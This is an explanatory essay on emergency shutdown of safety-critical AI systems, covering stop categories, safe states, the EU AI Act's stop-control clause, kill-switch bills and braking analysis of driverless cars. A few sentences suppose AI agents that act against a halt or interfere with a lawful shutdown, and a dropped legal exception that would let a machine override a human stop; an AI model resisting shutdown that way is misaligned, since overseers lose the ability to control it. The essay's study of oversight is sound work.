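# Context-sensitive emergency shutdown for safety-critical AI systems

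## What does it mean to stop a machine safely?

An emergency shutdown lets a person, or a monitor authorized to act for them, stop a machine at any moment. Factories, stations and laboratories have many of these shutdowns, usually operated by a red button. Safety-critical AI systems, such as driverless cars, automated aircraft and medical devices that adjust treatment by themselves, need one too, because nobody can foresee every way their software will fail. There is less agreement about what the button should make these systems do.

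Someone who sees a passenger's clothing caught in an escalator can press the stop button. The steps halt, and everyone on them is standing on an ordinary staircase. An airliner at cruising altitude can't stop safely where it is. It has to land first, which takes a runway, time, working controls and a human or automated pilot. People must be able to halt a safety-critical AI system at any time, but halting it can cause the harm that the stop is meant to prevent.

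Designers can make the stop as simple and immediate as possible and accept that it will sometimes hurt someone. Or they can build a context-sensitive shutdown, in which one stop command leads to different actions depending on the situation, each ending in a safe state. This adds machinery to the stop channel, which is everything that carries the command from the stop control (the button or lever) to the brakes and motors. Whether the extra machinery is worth having depends a good deal on what the machine would do if it lost power.

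### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without unacceptable risk. For many machines, that means standing still with the power off, but the definition doesn't require it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue for people who assess AI products, compares two machines that use AI to recognise their surroundings. If that software fails in a robot vacuum cleaner, switching the cleaner off is enough. In a moving driverless vehicle, the safe state may have to include a gradual loss of speed and warning signals. The same fault requires different responses because the machines differ in how much energy they are carrying when it occurs and who is nearby.

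Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can shut down into a safe state when it fails. Poretschkin and colleagues say the priority is to keep the damage as low as possible, even if that means losing the machine's whole function and, in extreme cases, the machine itself. A fail-operational system has to keep working through a failure, because shutting down is itself dangerous. The flight controls of an airliner are the standard example. They need duplicate computers, sensors and power sources to keep working, so engineers generally don't design machines this way if they can be shut down safely. Either sort of system may rely on a fallback, a simpler behaviour or controller that takes over when the main AI controller stops.

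Much equipment falls in between. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a fault-tolerant response, in which the machine keeps its basic functions through a brief, isolated failure and moves to the fail-safe state only if nobody can correct the fault. In their example, the object detector of an autonomous car gives a reading too uncertain to locate an obstacle. If the last reliable distance was large for the car's speed, the car can briefly ignore the bad reading. Otherwise it should brake at once.

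They also want developers to write down how quickly the fail-safe response must start, how reliably it must reach its end state, and how much damage is tolerable on the way there. The limit on damage is easy to forget, but it matters because a machine can hurt someone while it is reaching a safe state.

### Stop categories and the emergency stop

Machine builders have already worked out a version of this problem. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

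A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A level conveyor belt suits it well: friction brings the belt to rest within a short distance, the boxes stay where they are, and nothing about the resting belt needs electricity. (A steep conveyor is another matter, since the load can drag the belt backwards unless a brake holds it.)

A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. In a category 0 stop of an industrial robot arm, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, so it is less likely to hit somebody nearby.

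Category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on. Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* describes a "soft" stop of this sort, which keeps the motors live so that the robot's axes do not sag and work can resume without a restart.

ISO 13850 is the standard for emergency stops. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, cites two of the standard's central requirements, that a single human action must start the stop and that the stop must override all other functions. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the component maker wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergencies but category 2 is not. This is probably because category 2 leaves the motor powered, so it could start moving again if its controller is faulty. However, the button described in ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* stops a mobile robot's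 drive motors but keeps their torque on so that the robot does not slide on slopes.

Schneider Electric explains that the choice of stop category follows from a risk assessment of the machine. Designers therefore normally choose the category before the machine is built, and the person who later presses the button has no control over it. Some robots, however, select a category while operating. Universal Robots' arms use category 0 when they exceed a safety limit or when a fault occurs in the safety-related parts of the control system.

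The best argument for cutting power immediately is that a controlled stop needs a working controller, and the controller may be what has failed. *Definitions*, from Schneider Electric's product documentation, describes the controlled braking in a category 1 stop as "not safety-relevant", which leaves the power cut at the end as the part to rely on. But the same document warns people to keep out of the machine's zone of operation while an axis coasts down. Cutting the power removes the driving force but not the momentum, so a heavy spindle can run on for longer than it would if its motor were braking it.

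Cutting power immediately works worst on legged robots. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, needs motor power to stay standing. "Abruptly turning off motor power will cause the robot to drop", according to the company's *Robot Services*, which recommends a gentler command where possible. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes two levels of stop. One cuts power immediately. With the other, the robot tries to come to a halt, sits down and then loses power, which is in effect a category 1 stop.

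However, sitting down may take too long if a person's hand is in the mechanism. Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures*, for another legged robot, tell the operator to press the button immediately if there is a risk of collision or pinching, even though this cuts power to all the motors. They also warn that the legs do not lock afterwards, so the robot can still slide on a slope or a staircase, and that repeated needless use adds risk. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* says that the fall of a 150-pound humanoid may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft in June 2026.

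### Plants, reactors and railways

So far, this section has considered the machine in isolation. Perez arranges stopping problems by how much harder they become when the machine is not isolated. His base case is the simple stop, as on an escalator. Anyone nearby can see the hazard and may press the button (though in practice people sometimes walk past it), and pressing it rarely makes things worse. But the emergency stop acts immediately and can injure riders, so a spurious stop, one that occurs when nothing dangerous is happening, can itself cause harm. In the 1980s, Washington's metro had a separate "glide stop" for routine halts, which slowed the steps to rest over 60 inches, about a metre and a half.

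In a sequenced stop, the order of the steps matters. Perez's example is a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Cutting the power or closing a valve without regard to the state of the process may cause a runaway reaction, dangerous overpressure or a release of toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down by written procedure, backed up by an automatic shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves, then by relief valves, and then by physical containment. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act also provides for stopping work "in a safe and orderly manner" when a federal court halts a workplace because of imminent danger.

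The automatic layer is usually fail-safe in the strict sense, meaning that a loss of power or signal drives the process towards its safe state. In 2017 that property exposed an attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had planted malware, later named Triton, to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, but it accidentally tripped them, and investigators found it after the plant shut down.

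A nuclear reactor is the extreme case, because cooling, its most important function, matters even more after shutdown. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products already in the fuel keep decaying and producing heat. The usual textbook figure for this heat is 6 to 7 percent of full thermal power just after shutdown, a little over 1 percent after an hour, and roughly half a percent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 6.5 percent is about 195 megawatts, enough to melt the core without cooling. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as they should when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled the power supply for cooling, and three cores melted. A reactor is thus fail-safe with respect to its chain reaction but must be fail-operational with respect to its cooling, so a single label for the whole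 machine would be misleading.

Railways gave rise to what Perez calls the networked stop. A train stopped on an open line is a hazard to the train behind it. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway's rule book required the rear guard of a stopped train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying detonators (small charges that exploded under a wheel to warn the next driver) on the rail as he went. Radio, lineside telephones and track circuits now provide that warning, but word of the stop must still reach people and signals well beyond the train.

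The passenger alarm on current trains is already a context-sensitive control. If someone pulls it while the train is standing at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out. This is sensible, but unlike an immediate stop, it doesn't show passengers that the train has received the command. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off a train that stood partly in a tunnel. The alarm had worked as designed both times. A context-sensitive shutdown therefore needs another way to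 confirm that the machine has received the command.

Perez describes a fourth kind of stop, for AI agents whose activity is spread across many computers and that may act against the halt. Cars, aircraft and medical devices mostly pose the problems of sequenced and networked stops.

### A state from which someone can proceed

Critch and Krueger (2020) raise the same difficulty from computer science in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on extreme risks from AI. They point out that one possible definition of shutdown, the system "no longer exerting control over the environment", may be extremely unsafe if the system is controlling a car or an aircraft. They argue that people generally want a safe handoff of control to humans or other AI systems, of which shutdown is a special case. They suggest treating a safe shutdown as "entering a state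 from which a human controller can proceed safely".

By this definition, a safe stop also requires someone or something that can take over. A car whose software disengages in a bend at motorway speed, while the driver is looking at a phone, is off in the first sense but fails the test. An aircraft in level flight, with height to spare and a pilot who knows what has just happened, passes with every engine running. Being off is therefore neither enough nor always necessary. A good state to take over from is also different from a safe state. The aircraft is in a good state to take over from, but it will run out of fuel, so somebody still has to bring it to a safe state.

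A drawback of this definition is that the safety of the stop depends on the person taking over. Critch and Krueger mention drivers' reaction time, and note that a method for handing a car to one driver might not work for handing an automated air traffic control system to a room of controllers, who would have to coordinate. Poretschkin and colleagues would have assessors examine whether users can take over the AI's tasks at short notice, even after years of leaving those tasks to it. They warn that dependence on an AI application can make switching it off effectively impossible. Some machines also have no human controller at hand. Critch and Krueger propose using other AI systems as stand-ins for human controllers during early prototyping, but a driverless taxi with a passenger in the back seat needs a state that is safe with nobody taking over.

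### Decisions, motion and power

"Stop the AI" can mean stopping its decisions, stopping the machine's motion or therapy, or disconnecting the power supply. The difference hardly matters on an escalator, but it matters a great deal on a ventilator whose software adjusts the breathing support. A clinician who distrusts the software can stop its decisions and leave the machine pumping at fixed settings. Stopping the therapy leaves the patient without support. Disconnecting the power does too, unless a battery takes over, and may also silence the alarms.

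People can halt an AI's decisions from outside the model. A model's output becomes an action only when a conventional program executes it, as Perez points out, so withdrawing that program's permissions prevents further actions whatever the model produces. A clean stop must also deal with instructions that have already been sent. In a vehicle or robot, a fallback must hold the brakes or maintain balance once the decisions stop.

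Stopping a machine's motion is also different from cutting its power. Brooks Automation's soft stop ends the motion but leaves the power on, whereas a spindle can keep coasting after it loses power. Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, treats "emergency stop" and "emergency switching off" as separate terms. In the usual distinction, an emergency stop ends a dangerous movement, and emergency switching off disconnects a supply that might electrocute someone. Designers can confuse these targets without noticing. When Spot's software stop is in use, the computers that supervise the robot must keep checking in, and if one of them stops doing so, the robot turns off its motors. A lost connection, which is a problem with who is in charge, therefore cuts power to the motors and may make the robot fall.

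The worst case in Perez's history involved a machine that had already stopped. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away, and the train began to roll shortly before one in the morning. The derailment and fire killed forty-seven people. Regulators in Canada and the United States responded with orders on how railways must secure a stopped train.

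## What does the law require of a stop control?

The orders that followed Lac-Mégantic covered how railways must secure one kind of machine in one kind of place. Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a more general rule about stopping. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or adjust a patient's treatment. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer (the hospital, employer or other organisation that uses the system) has a separate duty to suspend its use.

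### Article 14(4)(e), phrase by phrase

Overseers must be able to intervene while the system is running or to interrupt it, using a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" after which it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The European Commission's *Article 14* gives this wording as of 27 July 2026.

The overseers are the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". In practice the deployer assigns them, so a hospital might choose its intensive-care nurses. Anyone may stop an escalator, but this clause doesn't entitle a passenger, a passer-by or a police officer to a stop button of their own. Perez objects that AI laws have excluded bystanders from the people whose knowledge of a danger counts. Even for the chosen overseers, the provider only has to make stopping possible, and the clause doesn't oblige anyone to use the control.

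The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and it requires built-in measures only "when technically feasible". A provider could plausibly argue that a program for ranking job applicants needs no emergency stop, but it would be much harder to argue this for a machine that can run someone over.

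The stop needn't be a physical button, since an on-screen key or a spoken command could count as "a similar procedure". ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, requires a single human action, but a procedure under this clause could take several steps. The clause also sets no time limit, which matters for context-sensitive shutdown because a car that takes twenty seconds to reach a lay-by and stop has still come to a halt.

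The last words are the hardest to interpret. Read literally, they require the AI system to halt, and that system may be only one part of the machine. This reading suits a ventilator that keeps pumping at fixed settings after its AI halts, but it would be absurd for a driverless car, because halting the software at speed leaves nobody in control. The requirement of a safe state therefore has to cover the vehicle as well as its software.

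The Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one, as Perez points out. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, essentially defines it as the state in which safety has been achieved. The designer of each machine therefore has to work out what its safe state is, and an assessor has to agree or disagree.

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives some guidance on who should control the stop. It calls for constraints that the system cannot override and an overseer who can decide "if, when and how to intervene". This is consistent with a design in which a separate, simple fallback brings the car to the roadside after a stop command. It is harder to reconcile with a design that lets the AI being stopped decide when to comply.

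### The exception that did not survive

The stop-control clause in the Commission's 2021 proposal ended at "a similar procedure" (European Parliament, 2024). It did not mention a safe state, so on its wording alone, a button that cut all power to a moving vehicle would have qualified. Amendment 319, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, added the requirement of a safe state, with an exception for cases in which stepping in would raise the risks or harm the system's performance, judged against the generally acknowledged state of the art (European Parliament, 2024).

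The final law kept the safe state and left out both parts of the exception.

The first part addressed a real problem, but it didn't make clear who would judge the risk, or when. It could have meant that a designer would decide in advance that a certain machine should have no stop control, or that the machine would judge, at the moment of the command, that the human was about to make things worse. The second part was far too broad, since stopping a system nearly always harms its performance.

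Without the exception, the provider has to find a safe way to stop the system and can't simply point out that stopping is dangerous. This favours a context-sensitive stop over one that the machine can override. I wouldn't rely heavily on the exception's removal as evidence of what legislators intended, because words are dropped in negotiations for many reasons. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" may also restore part of the exception.

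### Cars, aircraft, medical devices and machinery

The clause applies to fewer machines than its wording suggests. Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements, including Article 14, apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. Almost none of these requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section B, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes rules under those laws.

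The AI must also itself be a regulated product or a "safety component" of one, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an independent body. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation draft, explains that AI is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. One of the draft's examples is an AI system that triggers a "safe stop" in dangerous conditions. So if a designer uses AI to choose how a machine should stop, that AI may also be a high-risk system and need its own human oversight.

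Cars and aircraft have been in Section B since 2024, so Article 14(4)(e) doesn't bind their makers directly. Its influence depends on vehicle type-approval and aviation rules. Because those rules have their own timetables, there is no general date by which a car or an airliner must have the AI Act's stop control.

By contrast, the Commission text reproduced in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) places the medical devices regulation in Section A. If an insulin pump or a ventilator needs independent assessment, the clause therefore appears to directly bind the provider of its AI.

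Machinery was also in Section A until this summer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery regulations. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes recital 42, which moves machinery to Section B to simplify the rules for machines that use AI, so an industrial robot or a driverless forklift now falls mainly under machinery law. The recital's reasoning concerns only machinery.

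According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply and road-traffic management. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Article 14(4)(e) is therefore law, but as of October 2026 nobody has to comply with it yet.

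### What machinery law already requires

Machinery hasn't lost much by the move as far as stopping is concerned, because its own rules are more exact. The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027, and its stopping rules closely follow those of a directive from 2006. A machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop. That control takes priority over the start controls, and the machine must then cut the energy to the parts that moved. If the work requires the energy to stay on, the machine must monitor the stopped condition and maintain it. (These two cases roughly match stop categories 1 and 2.)

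For emergencies, the regulation requires a visible and quickly accessible device that stops the dangerous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, the device must also trigger protective movements, such as opening a press that has closed on someone's hand. Releasing the button must not restart the machine.

The regulation also has an exception of the kind that Parliament wanted in the AI Act. A machine needs no emergency stop if the device wouldn't lessen the risk, either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't allow the special measures that the danger calls for. But the manufacturer makes this judgement about a type of machine before sale and has to defend it in the risk assessment, rather than leaving it to the machine once someone presses the button.

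The regulation also requires that a remote supervisor be able to stop and start a self-driving mobile machine, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state. This rule comes closer than anything in the AI Act to describing a stop that involves further movement.

### The deployer's duty to suspend use

Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires the deployer to monitor a system in service using the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may still present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

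Perez sees a weakness in this, because the provider writes the instructions and the deployer has no independent means of finding the risks that remain. A hospital can notice that a device has behaved oddly with three patients, but it can't inspect the model to find out why. The duty to suspend use also includes no procedure for doing so safely. Suspending use is easy when the device is idle, but if a patient is connected to it, somebody needs a safe way to end or replace the treatment. For that, the deployer has to rely on what the provider built under Article 14.

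Public authorities can themselves restrict, withdraw or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling its use. According to Perez, they cannot require an overseer to press the Article 14 button.

### Korea, California and Congress

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision in its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization since 2020. Perez explains that the science minister may recommend that developers and providers adopt a shutdown function, but Article 60 does not require them to. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate the shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have "good cause" not to.

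A company could presumably plead good cause for refusing if an immediate shutdown would itself kill someone. That would give Korea something like the exception the EU left out, though a person would be accountable for the refusal. Perez doubts the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated institution behind it. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to carry it out.

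California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large AI models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered a model's training, the model itself and any derivatives under the developer's control. Before enacting one, a developer would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but this wouldn't obviously have covered harm to a single patient or a carful of passengers.

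The newest of these proposals is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure, and it had not become law when Perez revised his study on 4 October.

The bill covers companies that offer others access to AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop, and that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The sponsor's draft of 13 July requires such a company to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a serious incident has occurred, such as interference with a lawful shutdown or unintended conduct that kills ten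 people, the Secretary can order a proportionate response. The company must preserve the model and its records, tell operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, and disobeying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and graduated measures, including slowing a system down and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as requiring the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", but the July draft requires the Secretary only to consider throttling.

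The two American texts assign the weighing to different people. SB 1047 gave it to the developer, who knows the model but may not know what every customer has connected to it. The AI Kill Switch Act gives it to an official who drafts general rules, possibly long before an emergency. Neither gives it to the person who would best understand the local danger, such as the plant operator or the clinician at the bedside.

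### Forty instruments and 1,213 incidents

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Three of the seven are aimed at a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Korea's older framework act, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026. The other four mostly suspend a service or end someone's permission to use it. None of the forty specifies the order of steps for carrying out a stop.

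The figure of seven in forty from Perez's survey is good evidence that AI-specific law contains little about stopping, but it can't establish that safety-critical machines lack stop rules. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or corporate frameworks. Perez also left out laws about an existing activity that now involves AI, such as vehicle codes, and these include much of the law on stopping cars, aircraft and factory machines.

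His study of actual incidents uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Of its 1,480 incidents, he excluded 80 that he had used to develop his method and 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. He found no stop of any kind in 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80 percent. In the other 241, the stop usually came from a company, a regulator, a court or an infrastructure provider, and only 32 involved a technical cut-off inside the system.

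Perez also asked what was missing in cases where a stop was possible but didn't exist. For most harms it was legal or institutional authority, but for physical harms it was usually technology (51 of 64 cases). However, only 24 of those 51 cases involved vehicles or robots, while 18 involved chatbots and other conversational systems, mainly through self-harm or bad medical advice.

"Technology" here often doesn't mean a stop control. One of Perez's examples is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car's cameras failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The car had a brake pedal but couldn't detect the danger and act on it in time. The study is therefore better evidence for automatic monitors than for more or better stop buttons. Perez also assessed whether someone could have stopped a system, not whether stopping it would have been safe. None of the 1,213 incidents was classed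 as impossible to stop even in principle, but an aircraft in flight would also count as stoppable by that test, even though shutting it down could be dangerous.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded every incident in the first round. In the retained cases, they agreed 80 percent of the time on what had stopped the system, but only 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Because most incidents fall into the "no stop" category, two coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, although kappa can understate agreement when one answer is so common.

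Perez settled disagreements between the models by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the disputed cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems himself. He then checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake. The finding about physical harms depends on distinguishing missing law from missing technology, and no agreement figure exists to show how reliable that judgement is. The breakdown by type of harm was also exploratory, since Perez hadn't committed to it before seeing the data.

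"Stop" is also hard to define. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but not a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one running into a child. And the database collects things that went wrong and became public. If a supervisor presses a button and a robot arm halts short of someone's head, there may be nothing to report, so the true share of dangerous situations in which someone stops the machine could be much higher than 20 percent.

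## Why can stopping a driverless vehicle be dangerous?

The EU's AI Act leaves stopping cars to vehicle rules, which mostly treat the safe state as a standstill somewhere out of the way. But if a vehicle brakes hard, its passengers may fall and the car behind may hit it. Once it has stopped, it may be in the path of a lorry, a train or an ambulance. Moving it again can also be dangerous, as in San Francisco in October 2023, when a driverless taxi that had just hit a pedestrian dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

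### The car behind

Suppose two cars are travelling 30 metres apart on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph). The front car is driverless and receives a stop command. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

A car braking from speed *v* at constant deceleration *a* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. The driver behind travels 45 metres before braking and 56.25 metres while braking, a total of 101.25 metres.

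If the front car also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 56.25 metres. With the gap added, the second car has 86.25 metres in which to stop but needs 101.25, so it hits the front car. They collide 3.25 seconds after the front car starts to brake, with the second car going 12 m/s (43 km/h) faster.

If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, it travels 112.5 metres before stopping, which leaves the second car 142.5 metres to stop in. The cars don't collide while braking, either. The gap narrows to 21 metres after three seconds, when both are travelling at 18 m/s, and then widens. The second car stops about 41 metres behind the first.

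When both cars brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel out, so the gap must be at least as long as the distance the second driver covers while reacting. Here that distance is 45 metres, and the gap is only 30. The front car would have to keep its deceleration below about 6.3 m/s² to avoid the collision.

The result is sensitive to the reaction time. An engineering analysis filed by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) gives 2 to 3 seconds as the typical response time to an unexpected hazard at night. If the driver behind takes 3 seconds, even the gentle stop ends in a collision, with a speed difference of about 7 m/s at impact, compared with about 22 m/s for the hard stop.

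However, the gentle stop takes twice the distance. If someone is lying 80 metres ahead, the front car must brake harder than 4 m/s² and risk a collision from behind. If the road ahead is clear and a supervisor has pressed the button because the software is behaving oddly, the car has no need to brake that hard. The best deceleration therefore depends on what is in front of the car and how closely another vehicle is following it.

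Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an earlier simulation of the same problem by several members of the team. In it, a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that straight-line braking could be considered unsafe under their assumptions. They also argue that stopping without regard to the surroundings doesn't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which is a manoeuvre an automated vehicle performs to stop with as little risk as possible.

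### Passengers and test drivers

Hard braking can hurt people inside the vehicle even without a collision. On 20 February 2020, a driverless shuttle in the Linden area of Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly from 7.1 miles per hour, about jogging pace. One of its two passengers slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention, according to Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)*. The service had started that month, after 115 tests and tabletop exercises.

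Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme that ran the service, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the shuttle's steering. EasyMile, the French company that operated the shuttles, said the vehicle had made an emergency stop "as it is programmed to do for safety". The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), nevertheless suspended passenger operations for 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020).

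EasyMile later called the stop "the safest response" and said that subways and trams brake more abruptly, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). The defense is partly reasonable because software can't always distinguish a small steering error from the start of a large one, and a hard stop at 7 mph usually does little damage. But a shuttle moving that slowly also has time to brake gently, and this one apparently responded to a slight deviation as it would have to a serious one.

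The shuttles were to return with seat belts and more communication with passengers, according to Mass Transit's *Slight deviation in steering caused February sudden stop incident* (2020). Smart Columbus also planned adjustments that would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them. Seat belts were probably the more useful change, because they protect people whatever the reason for the stop.

They don't prevent every injury, though. In September 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury data from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. According to Engadget's summary, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, dozens of people testing vehicles for Waymo and Zoox suffered injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops and other driving errors. Sharp braking was the most common cause, and often the software was reacting to debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors said the company's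 driving software sometimes shut down altogether, which stopped the vehicle suddenly.

These figures are hard to interpret. OSHA requires employers to report only some injuries, and an injury rate can't be calculated without the distance driven. Test vehicles may also brake more erratically than those in public service. Engadget cites an insurance-industry finding that Waymo's robotaxis had about 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers last year, and some of that advantage may come from their readiness to brake. But crash statistics can miss injuries from spurious stops that don't cause a crash, such as a passenger's strained neck.

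### Where a car should stop

Where a driverless car stops can matter as much as how hard it brakes. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare stopping places for self-driving private cars. On a motorway, they consider a live traffic lane the worst, because of the difference in speed between the stopped car and approaching traffic. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. If the shoulder isn't safe enough, the car might continue to the next exit or a parking area, away from fast traffic, but it may have to drive there with a fault.

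On urban and rural roads, the speed difference is smaller and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles, so a stop in the lane is less critical. Kröger and Brettin still want the car moved aside if it can move safely. They call their ranking illustrative and say the order could change with real risk values. For example, a broken-down car on a narrow shoulder beside heavy lorries may be in more danger than the ranking suggests.

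Stopping on a level crossing is more dangerous than stopping in an ordinary lane, because a train can't steer around a car and may need more than a kilometre to stop. A car that receives a stop command on the tracks should drive clear of them before stopping, and cutting its power immediately would prevent that.

A stopped car can also endanger people some distance away if it blocks a fire engine or an ambulance. Emergency crews can wave a human driver onto a pavement or through a red light, but a driverless car may have nobody on board who can move it. Cruise's cars had interfered with emergency crews in San Francisco before the October 2023 crash. The problem grows when many vehicles stop at once, as robotaxis have in San Francisco and Wuhan.

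There is therefore a strong incentive to move a stopped car out of the way. But Kröger and Brettin point out that a remote assistant, a person who helps the vehicle from a distance, could lose the connection while moving it and leave it in a worse place. A fault could make the car swerve into the next lane. Other drivers who have seen the car standing still may not expect it to move.

Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the nearly thirty reasons they had listed for a minimal risk manoeuvre, using yes-or-no questions in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. In most cases the car could stop as intended. But many of the sequences of events ended with the car driving again for a while to reduce the risk, sometimes with its automated driving system partly defective. Kröger and Brettin assigned no probabilities, so the exercise can't show how often this would happen, but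 it does show that the hardest decision may come after the car has stopped.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In the Cruise crash, the car made that decision itself, about a twentieth of a second after stopping. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent's report is also heavily redacted.

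At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light in central San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
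|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, sent its first commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It moved off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detected a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels and began a second stop |
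| 8.8 | It came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled. Without the second stop, the Cruise car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

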